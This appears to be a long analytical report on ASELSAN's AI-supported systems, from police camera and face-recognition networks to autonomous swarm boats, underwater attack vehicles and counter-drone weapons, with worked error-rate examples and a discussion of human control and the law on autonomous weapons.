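Many ship types look alike. Crude oil tankers and refined-product tankers, for example, differ mainly in their cargo, which is not visible. Solmaz and colleagues took the 50 most common types and ran a sample of the images through VGG-F, an existing CNN, to turn each image into 4,096 numbers. They compressed these to 10, measured how much the types overlapped, and merged the closest ones, which left 26 classes. A person checked that the groups made sense.

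They then trained AlexNet, a 2012 CNN, on 8,192 images per class and tested it on 1,024 per class. No ship appeared in both sets, so the network couldn't score well by recognizing individual vessels. Its average accuracy across the classes was 73.14%, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

That score is probably higher than a coastal camera would have achieved. The team removed seven ship types that were hard to separate. One was general cargo, which had more photographs than any other type (324,561) but looked too much like container ships and vehicle carriers. A camera watching a strait would see general cargo ships often. Hobby photographs also tend to be close and well lit, and a network trained on them may do badly on thermal images. Later network designs are much better than AlexNet, so MARVEL's lasting value is in its images and labels. The team also proposed using it to check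 whether two pictures show the same ship, which would help a coastguard follow a vessel from one camera to the next.

### From a radar alert to a border patrol

On a land border, a radar usually detects movement first because it can watch a wide area in the dark. ASELSAN's ACAR is a ground surveillance radar for this job. A moving target shifts the frequency of the radar echo by 2v/λ, where v is the target's speed along the beam and λ is the wavelength. At 16 GHz, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second shifts the echo by about 150 hertz, and a car at 15 metres per second shifts it by about 1,600. A walker's swinging arms and legs also add a rhythmic pattern around the main shift that wheels don't produce. Software can use these differences to label the target as a person or a vehicle. Someone walking directly across the beam produces almost no shift and is harder to detect.

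The system then converts the radar's distance and bearing into a direction for the camera. At 5 kilometres, a bearing error of half a degree shifts the aim by about 44 metres, but a camera with a 2-degree view covers 175 metres, so the person should still be in the picture. An operator looks at the image and decides whether to send a patrol. The radar label saves the operator from checking every animal and swaying bush, but it doesn't show whether a person is a smuggler, a shepherd or a refugee.

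The European Union has paid for some of Turkey's border surveillance equipment. Der Spiegel reported in 2018 that EU funds had supplied security and surveillance technology worth more than €80 million, including €35.6 million for armoured Cobra II vehicles from the Turkish manufacturer Otokar. These sums don't show how much, if anything, went to ASELSAN.

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both reported in 2022 that Turkish forces had pushed Afghans back into Iran without hearing their asylum claims. Some of the Afghans described beatings or gunfire. Turkish law forbids returning people to a country where they face persecution or torture. The authorities deny carrying out pushbacks and point to the millions of Syrians Turkey has taken in. The dispute is about what patrols do after they find someone. Better detection could help them reach people in danger, or let them turn back more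 people before they can ask for protection.

### The police camera network

KGYS, the Urban Security Management System, is the police network of cameras and number-plate readers in Turkish towns and on roads. TRT Haber's *ASELSAN'ın yapay zeka destekli güvenlik sistemleri 81 ilde kullanımda* described it in June 2026 as AI-supported and in use in all 81 provinces. The company said the following month that the system covers 920 districts.

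The national police directorate's *2025 Performans Programı* (Emniyet Genel Müdürlüğü, 2025) defines the system as cameras, fixed plate readers and mobile plate readers. Officers use them to respond to crimes such as theft, direct teams during a pursuit, catch traffic offences and watch "toplumsal olaylar", a police term that covers protests and other crowd events. The software automatically checks passing cars against records of stolen and wanted vehicles.

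In Mavi Kocaeli's *Kocaeli'nin güvenliğinde yeni dönem* (2026), Ali Çelik, a police officer in the industrial province of Kocaeli, describes what happens next. Alerts and images go to officers in the field over an encrypted ASELSAN radio network, and in a crisis their body cameras can send pictures back to the centre. Çelik says the system has made police better at searching for suspicious vehicles and solving crimes, but he gives no figures. Kalaycı (2026), in *ASELSAN'ın Yapay Zeka Destekli Güvenliği 81 İlde Kullanılıyor*, calls the work in Kocaeli a successful field test, but Çelik's account reads as a description of routine use and includes no test results.

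The network has grown quickly. In April 2020, C4Defence reported that the police had received about 44,000 cameras, with another 2,048 on order. The later figures below are from the interior minister's announcement of New Year security measures, reported in Al Ain's *Yılbaşı güvenlik tedbirleri 4 gün boyunca uygulanacak*.

| Equipment | April 2020 | New Year 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KGYS cameras | about 44,000 delivered | 107,423 at 31,424 sites |
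| Plate readers | about 9,000 systems delivered | 15,539 cameras at 4,366 sites |
| Mobile plate readers | 200 on order | 1,064 vehicles |
| Face-recognition cameras | no figure | 6,708 |

The minister did not say who made the equipment, so the later column can't be used to count ASELSAN's deliveries. The minister also said that 115,854 officers would wear body cameras. Kalaycı puts the number of ASELSAN's ODAKAN body cameras above 450,000. That is hard to believe, because it exceeds the 325,267 people on duty for the whole New Year operation.

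SSB amended existing contracts to add $353.9 million of KGYS orders, with deliveries planned until the end of 2027, according to ASELSAN's stock exchange notice carried by Haber.aero. The added orders equal about 1% of ASELSAN's order backlog in September 2026.

### Why a good plate reader still produces false alerts

A plate reader finds the plate in an image, classifies each character and looks up the result in a list of wanted plates. Because errors add up across characters, a hypothetical reader that classified each character correctly 99.5% of the time would read a whole eight-character plate correctly about 96% of the time. Most misreadings do no harm, because neither the real number nor the misread one is on the list.

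The rarity of wanted cars matters more. In this example all the numbers are invented. Each day 10,000 cars pass a camera, and the police want five of them. The system detects 99% of wanted cars and wrongly matches 0.1% of the others:

- true alerts: 5 × 0.99 = 4.95, or about 5
- false alerts: 9,995 × 0.001 = 9.995, or about 10

Two out of three alerts are therefore wrong, although the system classifies more than 99.8% of cars correctly. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that proportion. Cutting the false-match rate to 0.01% would leave about one false alert a day.

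ASELSAN's GEKO plate reader also identifies a vehicle's make, type and colour, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN mobil yüz ve plaka tanıma sistemleriyle güvenliğe katkı sağlıyor*. These details can serve as a second check on a plate match. If the wanted vehicle is listed as a white van and the camera shows a red hatchback, an officer can dismiss the alert without stopping anyone. The check doesn't help when the list is outdated and the software correctly reads the plate of a vehicle the police no longer want.

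### Face recognition and the law

The police use face recognition, although the police directorate's description of KGYS for 2025 does not include it. The evidence includes the minister's count of 6,708 cameras and the company statement that Anadolu Ajansı reported in July 2026, which describes an ODAKAN mobile camera that checks faces against the police database within seconds. ASELSAN developed the camera with the police IT department and lists it among the equipment that works with KGYS. Another product, ROADGUARD, combines plate reading with face detection in vehicles, and Kalaycı reports that it is in use in 44 provinces.

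ASELSAN was already interested in biometrics in August 2020, when C4Defence's *Local and National Biometric Recognition System from ASELSAN* reported that the company would work with a Turkish firm, ONES, on access control by face, palm and fingerprint. Access control is an easier task, since a person at a door usually stands still and the system may only have to confirm one claimed identity.

A street camera system compares each passing face with every face on a list, so a longer list produces more false alerts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one comparison in a million gives a false match and the list holds 10,000 people. The chance that an innocent passer-by matches someone on it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. If 10,000 such people walk past, the system produces about 100 false alerts. ASELSAN's statement gives neither an error rate nor the size of the list.

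Turkey's 2016 data protection law (Law No. 6698) gives biometric data extra protection as a special category. But Article 28 exempts authorised public bodies when they process data to protect national security, public safety or public order. Much police use of face recognition could fall under that exemption. The main limits would then be the constitutional right to data protection and the laws governing the police.

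Opponents of such systems object most strongly to their use on crowds, because people may stay away from a lawful protest if cameras can identify them. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Turkey in cases against it, found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and free expression by using face recognition to identify him and then to locate and arrest him in the Moscow metro. The ruling is relevant because Turkish police use KGYS to monitor crowd events, though it doesn't forbid every use of face recognition.

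Turkish officials present the network as a way to prevent crime. The police directorate says KGYS allows effective checks that respect individual rights and freedoms, and ASELSAN says its face camera lets officers intervene in a controlled way. In a written question published by TBMM, the Turkish parliament, members have asked how many body cameras are in use, where they are and what will happen once their face-recognition feature becomes active.

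According to Sputnik Türkiye's *Bakan Tekin açıkladı* (2026), education minister Yusuf Tekin announced in June that all school cameras would join the police monitoring system from the new school year.

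## Unmanned vehicles and automated air defence

In a police camera network, software raises an alert and an officer decides how to respond, but in an unmanned vehicle or an air defence gun, software can also take over some of the later steps. The full sequence is navigating, detecting an object, classifying it, choosing it as a target and attacking it. Engineers can automate any of these steps without the others, so "autonomous" in a brochure could refer to any of the five.

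### Parts for other companies' drones

ASELSAN's older role in unmanned systems is that of a supplier. At a trade fair in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, its representatives still emphasised sensors, payloads and control equipment over finished vehicles, according to Army Recognition's *ASELSAN Reveals Subsystem-Focused Strategy for Military Autonomous Systems at UMEX 2026* (2026).

Baykar builds the unmanned jet Kızılelma and the software that flies it, while ASELSAN supplies its MURAD radar. In November 2025, Kızılelma used the radar to track a jet-powered target drone and shot it down with an air-to-air missile. ASELSAN's *Unmanned Vehicle (UxV) Solutions for Naval Warfare*, a 2025 slide deck, lists guiding missiles beyond visual range among the radar's modes. The radar therefore handles detection and part of the attack, while Baykar's control system and its operators choose the target.

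ASELSAN also makes cameras and weapon guidance for Baykar's drones. Savage and Panigrahy (2024) reported that mass production of the ASELFLIR-500 camera had begun, and that Baykar's TB3 was expected to carry it. Baykar's larger Akıncı has hit a test target using ASELSAN's Morfoz guidance kit, according to DonanımHaber's *AKINCI, MGK mühimmatıyla ilk atış testini tam isabetle tamamladı*.

ASELSAN says more about the operator's role in its jamming pods for drones. On one pod in the slides, the operator can control jamming and radar identification or leave both to the software. The pods identify radars "via MDF", which in electronic warfare normally means a mission data file, a list of known radars that specialists load before a flight. This suggests that the pods look signals up in that list, though a trained classifier could still supply some of the measurements.

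### Swarm boats

The Turkish navy has used ALBATROS boats as fast gunnery targets since 2017. The swarm version, ALBATROS-S, is 7.2 metres long and can exceed 40 knots. Yaylali (2021) reported in *IDEF 2021* that ASELSAN funded it privately to meet the needs of an SSB research programme. The first demonstration used four boats. In June 2022, two ALBATROS-S sailed with MİR, a different type of boat, according to Naval News' *Turkey’s Aselsan demonstrates new swarm USV capabilities* (2022). A later demonstration used eight boats.

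The slides show how ASELSAN's boats steer. A perception program takes in data from radar, cameras, a laser scanner, sonar and identification signals from other ships. A path planner then picks a route, and a controller turns it into speed and heading commands. A swarm controller coordinates the boats, and operators give orders from a control station or portable console.

The boats divide a task among themselves and can carry on after losing some of the group, according to Navy Recognition's *IDEF 2021* (2021). They can also split into smaller groups, as SSB's then president, İsmail Demir, said in Defence Turkey's *ASELSAN Demonstrates Swarm Capability with 8 ALBATROS-S USVs* (2023). A common way to share tasks is an auction, in which each boat sends the others an estimate, such as its travel time, for each task. Suppose boat A needs 4 minutes to reach point 1 and 5 to reach point 2, while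 boat B needs 5 and 9. If A takes its nearest point, B reaches the other after 9 minutes. If the boats compare estimates, A goes to point 2 and B to point 1, and both arrive after 5 minutes. When a boat drops out, the others can run the auction again.

For attacks, the slides describe "AI based engagement methods" that run without a central controller. ASELSAN used its software agents for both the attackers and the target, so the target could presumably learn to evade. The slides plot boat losses and hits on the target for a group of four boats, apparently from simulations. Such results depend heavily on how well the simulated ship and its guns match real ones, and the slides include no comparison with sea trials.

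In ASELSAN's live test on 8 October 2023, a Baykar TB2 drone detected a 22-metre ship off Mersin, and a control station then directed a swarm of eight ALBATROS-S boats towards it. One boat carried a warhead, hit the ship and sank it within minutes, according to Naval News' *SINKEX* (2023). The account doesn't specify whether a person steered the armed boat on its final run.

### When the link or satellite navigation fails

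Designers have to decide in advance whether a boat that loses communications will return home, continue its last task or choose a new one from what its own sensors detect. Daily Sabah reported that the swarm boats could continue their duties without communications, which could mean either of the last two. If an armed boat continues towards a ship that a person has already chosen, that person can no longer cancel the attack, but the software chooses the target only if the boat switches to another ship.

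Losing satellite navigation is easier to handle. The boat can estimate its position from its speed, heading and motion sensors, but errors build up. A one-degree heading error puts it about 175 metres off course after 10 kilometres, or eight minutes at 40 knots. The boat can correct the error by matching a radar image of the coast to a chart. ASELSAN's boats also carry satellite receivers that resist jamming.

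### TUFAN and KILIÇ

ASELSAN unveiled the attack boat TUFAN and the KILIÇ underwater vehicles at the SAHA exhibition in Istanbul in May 2026. All are expendable and carry warheads. TUFAN is about 8 metres long, with a top speed of 50 knots and a range of 200 nautical miles, according to NextGen Defense (2026). It can autonomously navigate, avoid obstacles and detect targets with cameras, according to Naval News' *ASELSAN at SAHA 2026* (2026), an article that ASELSAN sponsored. Several boats can form subgroups, with some scouting while others attack.

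DonanımHaber's *Aselsan’ın kamikaze İDA’sı TUFAN ilk kez suyla buluştu* adds "AI-supported target engagement" to the list. The phrase could mean that software keeps the boat pointed at a ship an operator has selected, or that the software also selects the ship. The sponsored article mentions no human approval step for TUFAN.

KILIÇ comes in two sizes. Yaylali (2026), in *SAHA 2026*, reports that KILIÇ 10 is 120 centimetres long and has a range of 10 nautical miles. KILIÇ 200 is 350 centimetres long and can travel 100 nautical miles, or 200 with an extra battery. ASELSAN claims that both operate fully autonomously and detect targets with AI support.

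Underwater vehicles are harder for people to control because radio waves barely penetrate the sea. A submerged vehicle can't use satellite navigation or a satellite link unless it raises an antenna. Sound travels much further, but a message takes about seven seconds to cover 10 kilometres, and acoustic modems can't carry useful live video at that distance. KILIÇ 10 has an optional fibre-optic cable that avoids these communication limits.

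Position errors also matter more underwater. A vehicle whose estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled would be 185 metres off after 10 nautical miles, more than the length of a typical frigate. KILIÇ 10 therefore needs a way to identify its target on the final approach, and *SAHA EXPO 2026* (Azman, 2026) describes a folding mast with optics for this purpose. KILIÇ 200 lacks the mast, and Azman expects it to be used mainly against ships lying idle in port. A person can choose such a target before launch, but can't easily check hours later whether the ship has left or a ferry has taken its berth.

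At a demonstration in August 2026, KILIÇ 10 relied on its operator more than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. Anadolu Ajansı's *İnsansız su altı sistemleri Deringöz ve Kılıç 10, TEKNOFEST Mavi Vatan'da yeteneklerini* describes software that detects targets, sends the data to a control station and tracks an object if the operator asks. The vehicle sailed at the event, but the report describes no attack.

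### What is in production

In Defense News' *Turkey's Aselsan eyes growth in networked, mass-producible weapons, CEO says* (2026), Akyol says that everything launched at SAHA, including these weapons, "could realistically be in inventory by 2027". This is not a mass-production target, since a few units taken by a navy for trials could count as inventory. SİPER-2, a long-range air defence missile system, has a firmer production date. Industry minister Mehmet Fatih Kacır says its serial production will start in 2027, according to TRT Haber's *SİPER-2'nin seri üretimi 2027'de başlayacak*.

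On 2 September, Yeni Akit's *KILIÇ ve TUFAN için seri üretim düğmesine basıldı!* (2026) announced that serial production of KILIÇ and TUFAN had started and described them as already on duty. Eleven days earlier, ASELSAN's chief executive, Akyol, had said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Ahmet Akyol* that the company was trying to bring underwater attack drones into the inventory step by step, which fits poorly with the claim that the two were already on duty.

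| Vehicle | Latest status |
| --- | --- |
| MARLIN, a 15-metre naval boat | Delivered; the Turkish navy's first unmanned surface vessel, dated January 2024 in ASELSAN's slides |
| ALBATROS-S | Tested with a live warhead in October 2023 |
| TUFAN | In the water by August 2026; serial production reported in September |
| KILIÇ 10 | Demonstrated in the water in August 2026; serial production reported in September |
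| KILIÇ 200 | Shown in May 2026; serial production of the KILIÇ family reported in September |

Akyol also named ALBATROS among the systems in the inventory. The navy has long used target boats of that name, so this doesn't prove that it owns armed ones.

According to the same interview, ASELSAN and the navy have begun building a centre in Istanbul to collect data from naval sensors and equip those sensors with AI. Recordings from real ships could ease the shortage of measured data that limits the published radar and camera work.

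On land, ASELSAN's main contribution is the weapon mount. UKAP, a tracked vehicle made by the Turkish company Katmerciler, carries ASELSAN's SARP, a gun that an operator aims and fires from a distance. ASELSAN has also shown its own small armed vehicle, ASLAN. With a remote-controlled gun, a soldier outside the vehicle still decides whether to fire, even if software keeps the gun pointed at a moving target.

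### Steel Dome: from radar track to weapon

Steel Dome connects weapons with very different ranges. Army Recognition's *WDS 2026* (2026) places KORKUT guns at the shortest range, the GÜRZ system in the middle and SİPER missiles at the longest. Jammers such as KORAL work alongside them.

A radar produces tracks, each an estimate of one object's position and speed. Command software merges tracks from several radars into a shared picture, giving more weight to the more precise measurements. If one radar is accurate to 100 metres and another to 50, a standard method weights them 20% and 80%, and the combined error is about 45 metres. The software must also work out whether two tracks belong to the same object, because a mistake can make one aircraft appear as two or leave an aircraft out of the picture.

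Next, the software ranks the threats, often by how soon each could reach the place the unit is defending. A drone 10 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, would arrive in 200 seconds. A cruise missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, would arrive in 120 seconds, so it ranks higher.

Choosing weapons is a classic optimisation problem. The software looks for the assignment that minimises the expected damage

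Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where Vⱼ is the damage threat j would do, pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the software assigns that weapon to that threat and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cruise missile would do 10 units of damage and the drone 1. An interceptor has a 90% chance against either, and a gun has an 80% chance against the drone but 20% against the missile. Sending the interceptor at the missile leaves an expected damage of 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2. Swapping the weapons leaves 10 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 8.1. None of this needs a trained network, although one could help classify the tracks.

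ASELSAN's air defence command systems include HERİKKS, in Turkish service for years, and the newer HAKİM. In systems like these, software merges tracks and ranks threats by itself because the air picture changes every few seconds. It usually recommends a weapon but leaves the choice to an operator. Firing can be manual or automatic, depending on the weapon and the mode its crew selects.

Public descriptions of Steel Dome leave that last step unclear. Army Recognition's *ASELSAN Reveals New Multi-Domain Warfare Architecture and Autonomous Combat Systems* (2026) refers to "autonomous engagement chains". Breaking Defense's sponsored article *ASELSAN at SAHA 2026* (2026) refers to "decision-making elements" that work with the sensors and weapons. These elements could be officers or programs.

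Parts of Steel Dome are already in service. ASELSAN handed over 47 vehicles worth $460 million in August 2025 and planned to deliver more than 150 components in 2026. *Aselsan sees Steel Dome evolving into broader nationwide air defence architecture* (Fiorenza, 2026) reports that Akyol told Janes the programme was growing into a nationwide network and that the company constantly updates it. Steel Dome therefore has no obvious completion date, and the delivery of individual parts does not show that all the links between them work.

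### GÖKALP, MİĞFER and EJDERHA

Small drones are a problem for this chain because they are cheap, numerous and often detected late. GÖKALP is an interceptor drone that destroys them by collision. ASELSAN calls it AI-powered and claims "fully automatic interception" in the May 2026 statement that Joint Forces News carried.

An interceptor will hit a moving target if the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks. Many missiles therefore turn with an acceleration of N·V·ω, where V is the closing speed, ω is how fast the direction to the target is changing, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. At a closing speed of 80 metres per second, with the direction changing by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second and N = 3, the interceptor must accelerate sideways at 12 metres per second squared. This method is old and simple, so the AI in GÖKALP is more likely to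 be in the camera software, which has to distinguish a small drone from a bird. The statement doesn't specify who orders the launch or whether an operator can call the interceptor back.

MİĞFER uses two smoothbore shotguns to protect an armoured vehicle. ASELSAN says the system detects and destroys small drones autonomously within 150 metres. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 5.4 seconds, so a crew member who needs three seconds to look at a screen and press a button would use more than half that time. ASELSAN showed both GÖKALP and MİĞFER in May 2026, and its statement includes no test results for either.

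More evidence supports EJDERHA, which emits a powerful microwave burst that induces damaging currents in a drone's circuits. The beam covers an area, so it can hit several drones at once. It also works on drones controlled through a cable, which radio jammers can't cut off. Its main weakness is distance, because the power reaching each square metre falls with the square of the range. A drone at 800 metres receives a sixteenth of the power it would at 200.

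In January 2026, ASELSAN tested EJDERHA in four attack scenarios at one of its sites. In one, the weapon stopped three cable-controlled drones at the same time, within seconds of being switched on. In another, it stopped one cable-controlled and one radio-controlled drone. It also affected the engine, wings and control motors of a larger fixed-wing Mugin drone. The reported range was hundreds of metres.

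The results are good evidence that the microwaves work against these drones, and testing cable-controlled ones was sensible because they have become common in Ukraine. But a trial on a handful of drones at the manufacturer's own site can't establish how often the weapon would fail, or how well it works against shielded electronics. The trial also provides little evidence about autonomy. ASELSAN described EJDERHA as "fully autonomous" in May, after adding a radar and better cameras to a new version.

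### Human control

ASELSAN's May statement describes all three anti-drone weapons as "autonomous" or "automatic" and doesn't mention human approval. Its naval slides list "human-machine collaboration" as a goal and show a control centre in a diagram of an eight-boat attack, but don't specify who authorises the strike. These are marketing documents, so the omission doesn't mean that nobody does, but a buyer or member of parliament couldn't tell from them whether a person must approve each attack, supervises and can stop it, or does neither.

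The legal case for limits starts from existing rules. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which spells out these rules and requires states to review new weapons, but the basic rules bind it as customary law. Applying them requires judging each situation. A classifier can label an object "ship", but the label is not enough to determine whether sinking it at that moment is lawful. Critics also argue that nobody may be answerable for a machine's mistake, and that letting software decide to kill a person is wrong in itself.

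The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people, or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It proposed limiting the targets, area and duration of use of other autonomous weapons, and requiring human supervision. The proposal would still allow weapons that shoot down drones, within those limits.

Defenders of automatic air defence argue that requiring approval for each shot would mean losing the vehicle and perhaps its crew. The figures for MİĞFER support this argument. Navies have accepted the same reasoning for decades with guns such as the American Phalanx, which can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Shooting down a drone also kills nobody aboard, since it carries no crew.

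Human approval can fail too. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The battery's human operators had little time and no good way to check the classification.

The argument from speed still has limits. MİĞFER's pellets could hit soldiers walking beside the vehicle, and an interceptor that misses a drone could hit someone when it falls. A commander can reduce these risks without approving each shot by limiting where, in which directions and for how long the automatic mode is on. The argument is also weaker at longer ranges. If a radar detects an aircraft 100 kilometres away flying at 250 metres per second, operators have more than six minutes to check that it isn't an airliner.

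It hardly applies to TUFAN or KILIÇ. Their users choose when to attack, and attacking a warship also means attacking its crew. The sponsored article on the SAHA launch lists port facilities and offshore energy assets among KILIÇ 200's targets. These are often civilian, and deciding whether one has become a lawful target requires information that a camera can't supply. The best technical argument for autonomy here is that an enemy may jam the link, but that risk justifies choosing the target before launch rather than letting the vehicle find another.

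States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. In those talks, Turkish diplomats have supported human control but considered a general ban premature while states disagree on a definition. In December 2023, the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution that expressed concern about these weapons and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. Turkey was one of 11 countries that abstained.

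The definition also matters particularly to Turkey, where the company STM makes the Kargu-2 attack drone. In 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya described the drone as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. It is still disputed whether one ever attacked a person this way.
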